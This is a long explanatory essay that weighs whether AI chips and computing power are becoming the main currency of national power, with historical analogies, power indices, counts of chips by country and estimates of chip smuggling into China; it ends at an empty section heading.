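# Are AI chips and computing power becoming the principal currency of power between nations?

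## What does it mean to call AI chips a currency of national power?

AI chips are processors built for the calculations AI requires, and the computing power they supply is usually called "compute". Since 2024, some strategists, company heads and officials have argued that a country's stock of these chips will come to decide how rich it is and how well it can fight, as its industry and navy once did. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present the idea in one paragraph, headed "AI Chips as the Currency of Economic Power". They write that as AI spreads through the economy, "the possession of advanced AI chips may define a nation's power". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

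### From chips to workers

The paragraph leaves several steps unstated. It starts from the premise that a state's influence has so far rested on wealth and population. Population mattered because skilled work required skilled people, and a country short of engineers had to spend two decades raising them or recruit them from abroad. AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, could change that. If agents become good enough, a large group of them running around the clock can do the work of a skilled workforce.

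A finished AI model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing, but each running copy occupies chips, so the supply of chips limits how many AI agents can work at once. Buying more chips therefore adds workers, which is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by "effectively turning capital into labor". They conclude that power will depend on both how capable AI systems are and how many chips are available to run them, and that nations with greater access to chips could outcompete the rest.

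How much chips add to a country's supply of skilled labour depends on how many workers' output one chip can match, a number nobody knows. Call that number *a*. If a country has *H* skilled workers and *C* chips, its supply of skilled labour is *H* + *aC*. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one country has 100 million workers and 1 million chips, and another has 20 million workers and 5 million chips. If a chip matches one worker, the totals are 101 million and 25 million, and the country with more workers is far ahead. If a chip matches fifty workers, the totals are 150 million and 270 million, and the country with more chips is well ahead. The totals are equal at *a* = 20. Better models raise *a*, so on this reasoning population gradually matters less as AI improves.

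Adding the two terms also assumes that agents' work can replace people's work, which is plausible for software but doubtful for laying cable or holding a trench. Where the two kinds of work depend on each other, a country that keeps adding agents will run short of people, so the size of its population still matters.

### Other uses of the phrase

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had used the word a year earlier to make a different point, about markets. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, from March 2024, he predicts that compute will be "the currency of the future" and perhaps the most precious commodity in the world. He argues that demand for phone chips is limited because most people own one phone and replace it every couple of years. He thinks compute will be more like energy, with use depending on price. If it is cheap, he will have it read his email all day; if it is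 expensive, people may save it for curing cancer. He concludes that the world should invest heavily in making more. He is forecasting demand for something his company buys on an enormous scale, and he hardly mentions states.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, opens with the statement that "AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power". It argues this on the grounds that a country that hosts compute can tax it, regulate it and control who uses it, and that countries that fail to adopt AI at scale risk losing output and influence to those that do.

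Officials now talk in much the same way. Evertiq's *US launches “Pax Silica” initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, as saying "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". The United States and six partners founded Pax Silica, a coalition on chip supply chains, in December 2025. The European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

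### What the chips do, and how to count them

Developers use AI chips mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing a vast body of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its answers improve. Inference runs the finished model for its users. Very roughly, training determines how good a country's AI is and inference determines how much of it can work at once, the two quantities in the argument about agents. Both use the same chips, as do developers' research experiments, which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* lists as a separate use.

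The chips sit in data centres, where thousands of them are wired together and supplied with power and cooling. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 times the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The site has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, slightly more than a typical nuclear power plant produces, and cost $35 billion, or about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power. Such records are soon broken, as the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, citing Bank of America research, report that chips and other computing equipment make up around 80 percent of a data centre's capital cost, so most of the money goes on hardware that costs much the same everywhere.

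Several companies work on an AI chip before it reaches a data centre. A company such as Nvidia or Google designs it. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the circuits onto silicon. For the leading AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan's TSMC, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Packaging then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and this memory, not the processors, held back production in 2025. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers. Hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run the largest data centres, install many of these servers and rent out part of the capacity.

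Comparing national stocks of chips requires a common unit, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates it by dividing the number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers) that a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses this unit to add up the main vendors' sales and gives a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

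The H100-equivalent is a rating on paper, and a chip's practical value depends on the work it does, as Epoch AI acknowledges. This complicates an argument about agents, because two countries with equal stocks on paper could run very different numbers of them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6 while raw computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, so each H100-equivalent came to support nearly 1.8 times as many agents as before. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes a benchmark that counts active agents directly, on which Nvidia's GB300 scored twenty times as high as the H100's generation. The benchmark compares whole installations, so the result does not translate chip for chip, but twenty is far above the GB200's rating of 2.53 H100-equivalents.

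A further difficulty is that the user of a chip may not own it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million), and virtually all of them belonged to cloud companies that rented them out. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "possession" of chips in one sentence and "access" to them in another, as if the two went together, but a country, like OpenAI, can have access to chips it does not own. A data centre may stand in one state, belong to a company from a second and serve customers in a third, and it is unclear which of the three "has" the compute. A large stock of chips also does not imply the best AI. According to Epoch AI, most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, the work of building and running the most capable models.

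### Three senses of "currency"

Money measures value, pays for things, and holds its worth until the owner exchanges it for something else. Writers attribute all three functions to compute, often without distinguishing them.

Chips could be a currency in the sense that they measure power. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, argued that compute had become the new benchmark of global power, according to The Innovator's *State Of Compute*. The number of chips a country has could be a good measure of its power even if chips did nothing for it, because rich states buy more chips, just as they buy more cars. To show that chips are also a source of power, one has to show that a state which gains chips becomes stronger when everything else about it stays the same.

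Chips can also be a currency in the sense of a means of payment and pressure, which depends on how much other countries need them. A state can offer chips as a reward or withhold them as a punishment. In a speech recorded in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), Helberg complained that opponents were using dependency as "a leash" and promised America's friends a part in its AI boom. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host data centres to the members of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power would give a host country leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. A state may have this kind of power with few chips of its own, as the Netherlands does to some extent through ASML.

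Hendrycks and colleagues rely most on the sense of "currency" as conversion, the turning of a resource into results. Money is useful because its owner can turn it into bread or artillery, and compute would be like money if it could be turned into research, goods and weapons as easily. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that compute may become "directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labor" over the coming decade or decades. Compute is a poor store of value, though. Owners replace chips and servers every three to six years, idle chip time cannot be recovered, and AI capabilities, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe, "cannot be stockpiled". A hall full of chips is more like a factory than a reserve of gold or oil, because it produces value only while it runs.

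Evidence for one sense is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a ban on chip sales hurts a rival's AI companies, that shows chips can be used to put pressure on other countries, but it doesn't show whether they make their owner's economy grow.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that AI matters to national power and compute matters to AI. Few people who follow the subject would deny this, but the same is true of electricity and engineers, and nobody concludes that engineers are the currency of power. The strong claim is that compute matters more than any other source of power, including population, industry, energy, money, territory and allies. Only the strong claim would justify calling compute the *principal* currency.

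The writers above sit at different points between the two. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to hold a hedged version of the strong claim. They write that chips "may" define a nation's power, and that economic power may depend on how many it has once agents "generate clear economic value". They are further from the strong claim when they discuss military strength. They recall that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany's more systematic use of it gave it an advantage in the Second. Even if a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all thinking) designed a missile shield, how fast a country could build it might still depend on the industry it already had. At one point they link economic strength to chip production and military power to drone manufacturing. They also fear that AI could produce superweapons, but that is a separate argument about a sudden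 breakthrough. Their text supports a strong claim about economic power, but only once agents generate clear economic value, which they have yet to do across whole economies.

Most of the IAPS paper makes a more modest claim. It calls compute a strategic resource "of very high importance", in the class of oil and steel, which leaves room for other resources of equal weight. But it closes with a stronger claim, an unnamed researcher's remark that compute is "the primary means of production of the future".

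Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that AI depends on talent, data and compute, and that compute responds best to deliberate policy because governments can amass it fastest and see where it is, and because a handful of suppliers control it. This is a sound reason for a ministry to concentrate on chips, but it doesn't establish the strong claim, because it doesn't show that chips contribute more than talent does.

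### Five tests

The strong claim is a chain of five propositions, and it needs all of them.

1. Compute must be scarce and countable. A resource that everyone has in plenty gives nobody an edge. So far scarcity seems real: Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. This is in spite of a building boom in which quarterly additions to the world's computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, on Epoch AI's figures. Counting is possible, but the paper rating and the number of working agents are already drifting apart.

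2. Those who hold compute must be able to keep rivals from it. Chips are physical objects from very few suppliers, which gives governments a grip on them that they lack on an algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues would track and license them as states track enriched uranium. A rival slips that grip if it can make good chips itself, smuggle them, or simply rent them by the hour in a third country.

3. More compute must yield better AI. IAPS takes on an objection from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who argued in 2025 that American controls were teaching Chinese companies to do more with less. Its answer is that if having less were an advantage, governments would tax imports of AI chips and companies would sell off their stocks, whereas both are buying. Efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips to run them on. This disposes of the idea that shortage is a blessing. It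 does not settle how much better a country's AI becomes when its stock of chips doubles.

4. Better AI must yield wealth and armed force. Models do nothing for a country until its firms, laboratories and armies put them to use, and a state may lead in building AI while a rival leads in using it. How far ownership of the best systems brings the gains along with it, and how far the gains go to whoever adopts them widely, is the main point in dispute between the strong claim and its critics.

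5. Compute must outweigh other resources. This is the hardest test, because states and companies obtain compute by spending other things. If any rich country can buy all the chips it wants, money is the deeper currency and chips are among its purchases. Electricity raises the same doubt. In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built for a 100-megawatt American data centre, a year's delay in starting up costs about $550 million, more than a doubling of the price of power would, and the commonest cause of delay is the wait for a connection to the grid. To pass, a state rich in compute would have to prevail over one richer in people, factories or energy, and keep its lead while the rival tried to turn those assets into compute of its own.

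## What made coal, oil and navies decisive, and are AI chips like them?

Testing whether compute matters more than people, factories or energy requires a way to compare them. Scholars of international relations have looked for one since the 1960s, and their results depend heavily on what they count.

### Measuring the power of a state

The most widely used yardstick is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on wars and the states that fight them. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022 and six resources. The project works out each state's share of the world total for each resource and takes the plain average:

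CINC = (share of total population + urban population + iron and steel production + energy consumption + military personnel + military expenditure) ÷ 6

A state with a tenth of the world's people, steel and everything else scores 0.1, and the scores of all states add up to 1.

Most of these components increase with a country's size. CINC has ranked China above the United States since the second half of the 1990s, when the average Chinese income was a small fraction of the American. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews, 2022) uses a different index, and in its scenarios China most often overtakes the United States in the early 2040s. The two indices therefore disagree by more than forty years about when China moves ahead. The CINC scores are also sensitive to data errors. Correlates of War reports that one mistyped entry, the number of Russian soldiers in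 2000, had raised Russia's score from 0.05 to 0.11.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that CINC and GDP are poor measures of power because they count a country's gross resources and ignore what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. Only what is left over can be used to compete with a rival. Nobody publishes that figure, so he approximates it by multiplying GDP by GDP per head.

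Nineteenth-century China is his most striking case. It had the world's largest economy for much of the century and an enormous army, yet it lost both Opium Wars, and foreign powers took ports and territory from it. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated China's output in 1870 at about $190 billion in 1990 dollars, nearly twice Britain's $100 billion. But Britain produced about $3,190 per head and China only $530. Multiplying output by output per head makes Britain more than three times as strong.

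Beckley's product equals GDP squared divided by population, so it rises more when AI agents increase output than when a larger population does. If a country's output grows by 10 percent because it has 10 percent more people, its score rises by 10 percent. If output grows by 10 percent because agents do more of the work, the score rises by 21 percent. His measure would therefore favour countries rich in chips, but only if the chips raised output. It would also magnify errors in GDP figures. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that Nigeria's GDP grew by 89 percent overnight in 2014, when statisticians revised the way they calculated it. By Beckley's formula, that revision would have made Nigeria more than three and a half times as powerful.

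### Compute as a seventh component

Suppose someone adds compute to CINC, and China scores 23 percent on the six existing components while the United States scores 14 percent (both figures are invented). Epoch AI's 2025 estimates, quoted by IAPS, put 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in the United States and 15 percent in China. If compute is measured by these shares and has weight *w*, a country's new score is (1 − *w*) times its old score plus *w* times its share of compute.

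| Weight on compute | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 20.1% |
| One seventh (equal weights) | 21.9% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 19.0% | 44.5% |

With equal weights of 14.3 percent, as CINC's own rule requires, the United States narrowly leads. If compute's weight falls below 13 percent, China regains the lead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* instead counts chips by owner, wherever the chips are located. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that of five American hyperscalers alone at 71 percent. With those figures, China leads only if compute's weight is below 12 percent.

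The index provides no basis for deciding how much weight compute should get. Someone who already believes that compute is the principal currency of power will give it half the total or more, and the United States will easily rank first, but that ranking follows from the belief and so isn't evidence for it. The index also involves some double counting, because energy consumption already includes the electricity that data centres use.

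Kitchen considers all such weights arbitrary because different resources have no common standard of measurement and most convert poorly into one another. An army, for example, cannot easily become a trade surplus. This bears directly on whether any resource can serve as a currency of power. He also warns against treating resources as power itself, since they only give their owner a chance of prevailing, and that chance depends on the opponent and the dispute. The United States did not get what it wanted in Vietnam, though few people would say it was weaker than North Vietnam in the 1960s.

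AI chips are a better candidate for a currency than most resources because their operator can switch them from drafting contracts to analysing satellite pictures in minutes, whereas a shipyard can build little except ships. But chips produce only computation, and using it to make steel or occupy territory takes other resources.

### When an asset is strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, avoid adding up national power altogether. They ask which goods and technologies need attention from the top of a government, and they answer with a formula:

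Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's usefulness to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a gain or loss that falls on people outside a transaction, so firms, or an army and a navy each acting in its own interest, will buy too much or too little. Nationalization is the degree to which that gain or loss falls on one nation and not its rivals. The three terms are multiplied, so if any of them is zero, the product is zero. Machine guns are essential to infantry, but almost any country can make or buy them, so Ding and Dafoe do not count them as strategic. Basic medical research has large benefits for people outside the transaction, but rival nations share them.

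AI chips matter because of the AI they run, so their importance depends on how much AI adds to economic output and military power.

The externalities of chips are easier to establish. Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds and find all of them in chips generally, as in oil. Chips have a "cumulative" logic because manufacturers learn from producing each generation how to make the next, which leaves newcomers far behind. They have an "infrastructure" logic because better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots, and the chipmaker cannot charge for every benefit. Ding and Dafoe concede that in some research, semiconductor firms capture most of these gains, which would weaken the case for state support. Chips also have a "dependency" logic because a country that buys an essential input from a handful of foreign suppliers risks losing it.

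The result on nationalization is mixed. A government can stop chip shipments at the border, so it can choose which country is harmed by dependence. The benefits of AI are harder to confine, because data centres serve foreign customers and rivals can use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Chips therefore look more strategic as something to withhold than as a source of benefits for their owner alone.

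Ding and Dafoe nevertheless think the infrastructure logic matters most for AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology, which can improve many sectors as electricity did. Ding later built a theory of national power on how such technologies spread. In 2020 he and Dafoe already thought dependency was getting too much attention, and they pointed to a conflict between the logics. American firms then had about half the world market for chip-making equipment. Restricting their sales to China might slow China's army, but it could also give competitors in Europe and Japan more revenue and the experience that comes with it.

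An asset can have a high strategic score without being the currency of power. In 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced that it was closing. It was the only maker of a rayon fibre that the United States needed for missiles and rockets, so officials had to negotiate a deal to keep it open. The fibre was important enough to need the government's attention, but a country's stock of it was not a measure of its power. Assets can also stop being strategic. Ding and Dafoe no longer count steel as strategic, because the methods of making it have become standard and have spread. This has not happened to chips so far, because manufacturers have kept advancing the technology before others could catch up.

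### Coal, factories and fleets

Coal is the closest precedent for the claim that chips turn capital into labour. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the Yale historian Paul Kennedy repeats a calculation that Britain's steam engines in 1870 had a capacity of about 4 million horsepower, equal to the muscle power of 40 million men, in a country of about 31 million people. That many labourers would have eaten more than three times the country's wheat harvest, while the engines needed only coal. The argument about agents adds machines to people in the same way, but counts skilled work instead of muscle. Britain's added power helps to explain how a small country came to dominate one with more than ten times its population.

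But China also had some of the largest coal deposits on earth. Britain's advantage was that it had the engines, the mills and railways that used them, and the people who knew how to build and run them, without which owning coal was of little use.

In *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890), the American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan argued that command of the sea had decided the great European wars of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, because it protected a state's own trade and cut off its enemy's. Mahan's "sea power" included much more than warships, though governments read the book as an argument for battleships. He thought a country also needed goods to sell, merchant ships to carry them and colonies to trade with, and that its geography, population and form of government affected whether it could keep a fleet at sea.

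Kennedy goes further in *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), arguing that naval strength is largely a product of economic strength. Britain's fleet depended on shipyards, which in turn depended on the Treasury's ability to borrow. By his figures, loans paid for roughly a third of Britain's war spending between 1688 and 1815. France had far more people but had to pay higher interest. As Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from about 23 percent in 1880 to under 14 percent in 1913, its naval supremacy became harder to sustain. Britain made an alliance with Japan and brought ships home from distant stations to face Germany.

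If chips are like ships, money is the more basic source of power, and the strong claim fails. Its defenders can reply that chips might strengthen the economy that pays for them much more than a fleet did. Mahan thought that navies also strengthened the economy, by protecting trade, but AI chips might help design their successors and do work such as accounting, which no battleship could.

Fleets also became obsolete when better designs appeared, as AI chips do. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, it outclassed every battleship afloat, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to compete from a more equal start. But Britain built its warships in its own yards, whereas the United States relies on factories in Taiwan for most of its best chips. A battleship could also blockade a port by itself, while a chip adds no force until someone uses it in a weapon or to support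 a plan.

### Oil

The navy soon gave oil its strategic value. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, had to decide whether British warships should burn oil instead of coal. Oil gave them more speed and range, but it had to come from distant countries, while Britain had plenty of its own steam coal. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, Churchill accepted a dependency to get better infrastructure, much as a country does today when it builds its AI on foreign chips.

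Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, argue that oil is a better guide to chips and AI than nuclear technology, the more usual comparison. Private companies dominate both the oil and chip industries, ordinary economies depend on their products, and states compete over their vulnerable supply chains. These things are false, or much less true, of nuclear weapons. Their policy advice is less convincing. They want international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips, but the bottlenecks in 2025 were in manufacturing, specifically packaging and memory.

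IAPS bases its comparison on scarcity, concentration and control, and its main historical example is the American oil embargo of 1941. Japan depended on the United States for 80 percent of its oil, according to Ding and Dafoe, and the embargo had devastating effects on its armed forces. It also helped bring on the war, since Japan set out to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

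An embargo on chips would work quite differently from one on oil, because using a chip doesn't consume it. An economy burns so much oil that stockpiling enough is difficult, and ships stop when their fuel runs out. A country cut off from new chips keeps all those it has, and they go on working for years, even as they age, but it falls behind countries that can still add more. Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents, and one can buy no more while the other's stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the recent rate for the world as a whole. After two years, the first country's share of their combined stock has fallen from 50 percent to 13. That hurts the first country if the two are in a race, but much less if a million chips are enough for what it wants to do.

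Chip supply is more concentrated than oil supply has been in modern times. IAPS reports that TSMC makes an estimated 90 percent of leading-edge processors and that Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, whereas the largest oil producer, the United States, pumps roughly a fifth of the world's oil. That makes chips easier to withhold. But a determined state can try to build its own chip factories, while a country without oil cannot create an oil field.

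A country cut off from a vital good has a reason to develop its own supply. In the First World War, the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, an essential ingredient of explosives. German chemists made synthetic nitrogen instead, and Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might otherwise have lost the war much earlier. The precedent shows that a country can overcome a chokepoint, but how long that takes depends on the technology, and advanced chips are far harder to make than nitrates.

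Kumar (2026) points out in *The Endless Chip War* that states have competed for chips since the 1960s, when they guided missiles and spacecraft, and that the United States successfully denied the technology to the Soviet Union. Rakesh Kumar, who has spent two decades in and around the industry, believes that this crippled Soviet precision weapons and economic management and caused Moscow to lose the Cold War. That gives too much weight to one cause, given the Soviet economy's other weaknesses. Still, a shortage of chips did lasting military harm to a state rich in people, steel and oil. Kumar considers today's stakes different but "not necessarily higher", and he does not conclude that AI has made chips decisive for the first time.

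### Uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which they call "the linchpin of atomic power". They write that states which secured uranium could enforce regulations, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and they think AI chips have similar strategic importance. They use the comparison mainly to argue for keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states.

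This is only half right historically. Governments worried about uranium supplies in the 1940s, but Ding and Dafoe note that the ore turned out to be plentiful and widespread. Enrichment, the industrial process that concentrates uranium's fissile part, was much harder to obtain. An enrichment plant is therefore the better counterpart to a chip factory, and control over such plants has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it.

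The comparison to uranium also fits poorly with the same paper's comparison to money. A few dozen warheads can deter a superpower, and a state that has 999 gains little safety from one more. Money has no such threshold, and neither does compute in the argument about agents. If AI works like uranium, a modest national stock of chips might be enough for security, and counting chips would be a poor way to rank great powers. If it works like money, keeping chips from terrorists does little to settle the contest between the United States and China, which both have many.

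AI chips are harder to police than fissile material because hospitals and banks have ordinary reasons to want them, while weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses. Chips also don't last as long as uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years.

### A diagram of AI power

One recent attempt to include AI in a theory of national power, *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), draws on air forces instead. It defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI, and presents a causal loop diagram of it. In such a diagram, arrows show how a change in one variable raises or lowers another. Where the arrows form a closed loop, growth can reinforce or limit itself. Timothy Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Asmeret Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories.

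Clancy and Naugle build their diagram up from the server cabinet to the data centre and then to the nation. At each level, compute requires chips, electricity and water, while new frontier models also need data and skilled staff. Growth in AI raises demand for these inputs, the shortage prompts investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay. If it arrives too late, growth stalls. Delays differ between inputs, so a country with plenty of chips may have to wait for power stations. Clancy and Naugle expect national AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, growing fast and then levelling off as resources run short, though foreign supplies can postpone this. The diagram also includes an adversary that builds up its own inputs and tries to degrade its rival's.

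For national power in AI they propose four measures: total computing power, and the number of frontier models a country can field from the latest generation, from the last three generations and from all generations. They separate the generations because, they reason, a small fleet of the newest fighters would do well against a larger fleet of much older aircraft. They define sovereignty as the fraction of this computing power and these models that a country controls itself. This distinguishes capacity a country owns from capacity it rents. A state that runs its AI on another country's data centres can lose access if the host changes its mind, as can an air force that flies from another country's airfields.

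Computing power is measured in zettaFLOPS, and one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion calculations per second. Clancy and Naugle rate an H100 chip at 4 petaFLOPS (4,000 trillion calculations per second), so one zettaFLOPS takes 250,000 chips. Epoch AI rates the same chip at about half that, which raises the number to about 505,000. The higher rating assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation. Using different ratings for different countries could double one country's apparent computing power.

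Clancy and Naugle call their model preliminary. It has no equations yet and omits improvements in AI efficiency, which could change how much power a given number of calculations yields. The model is most useful on the supply side, where it shows compute depending on electricity and skilled labour, which rank below compute in the strong claim. It offers no evidence about whether compute brings power, because Clancy and Naugle assume from the start that a nation's total zettaFLOPS determine its power in AI.

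## Which countries hold and make the world's AI chips?

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These are the latest national shares from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent. These include Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, without which nobody could make a leading AI chip.

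### Three ways of counting

The same research group has counted the world's chips in two other ways, and its results for China run from 5 to 15 percent.

| Method | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and production records, by country of arrival | Since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| List of known clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chip sales, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers alone) | Just over 5% |

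Customs records show where shipments go and what they are worth. Estimating computing power from them requires assumptions about which chips the servers contain, and the records are accurate only if the paperwork is honest.

Researchers compiled the cluster count, a list of groups of linked AI chips, from company announcements, news reports and similar evidence. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, which used to rank high in supercomputing, had very little AI computing power. Chinese operators disclose less than American ones, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. China's share of the world total could still be lower than the count suggests, because the list also misses sites elsewhere. The count is also nineteen months old, a long time in this industry.

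Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing among buyers the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of large orders. "China" here means companies based in mainland China, whether or not the state has a stake in them. Their 5 percent share excludes smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, Britain 523 and China 449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Stanford HAI warns that such counts ignore how large the buildings are and how much computing they do.

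The survey also estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is probably too low. Its quarterly series shows growth of 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only half a million in the fourth, probably because the fourth-quarter data were incomplete. Epoch AI later estimated that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents make up roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Stanford HAI and the Federal Reserve both take their AI compute figures from Epoch AI, so they do not independently confirm its estimates.

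### Location, ownership and control

The 71 percent and 72 percent in the table are close by coincidence. The 71 percent covers five companies' chips worldwide, and these companies commonly build data centres abroad. The 72 percent covers all chips in the United States, including those of other owners such as SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' share has risen from 63 percent at the start of 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated.

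Liu and Turobov (2026), of the University of Cambridge, draw the same distinction for the whole industry in *AI supply chain country report*. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity, and record which ones each country's companies supply and which are located on its territory. Swiss companies supply nine, but only one is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are located in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips. They add that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

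Control over chips depends on whose laws the owner and the operator must obey, and on who can shut the site down. Suppose a Chinese company rents 10,000 American-owned chips in Malaysia. American rules generally permit this, with restrictions on certain users and uses. In ordinary times the Chinese company gets nearly all the benefit of owning the chips. In a crisis, though, Washington could tell the owner to end the contract or Malaysia could close the site, and Beijing could do little about either. China's 10 percent is a fair guide to what it could rely on in a confrontation, but it understates what Chinese companies can use now.

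Private companies own most of the chips in the American share. They rent them to customers, train models on them and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes, use them to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. The US government would have to buy, borrow or commandeer this capacity before it could use it for state purposes.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of all AI compute in China.

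The researchers estimated the total number of smuggled chips from both supply and demand, since every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer in China. On the supply side, they added up the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of this. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centres hold.

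The researchers lowered this total because courts have not ruled on many of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling is discovered. Their median estimate was 530,000.

The researchers estimated the buyers' end by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Newspapers had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, but each might sell anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After the researchers allowed for buyers who bypass dealers, the median estimate was 700,000 chips. They ran both the supply and buyer calculations many times, drawing each uncertain number at random from its range, and averaged the results with more weight on the supply end.

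The detection rate is the weakest number. If investigators find 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total is a quarter larger than the known cases, but if they find 10 percent, it is ten times as large. The researchers allow for any rate between the two and base their central guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier work doesn't narrow the range much. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were being smuggled into China in 2024, not far below Epoch AI's 169,000 for the same year. But Epoch AI took much of its model of the dealers from CNAS, so the two estimates should be similar.

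Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap with Malaysia alone would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Smuggling could explain most of the difference between the ownership count and the customs count. By the end of 2025, China had made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 6 percent of a world stock of 20 million. Adding smuggled chips raises its share to 9 percent, or to 14 percent at the highest estimate, which is still only about a fifth of the American share.

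### Who makes the chips

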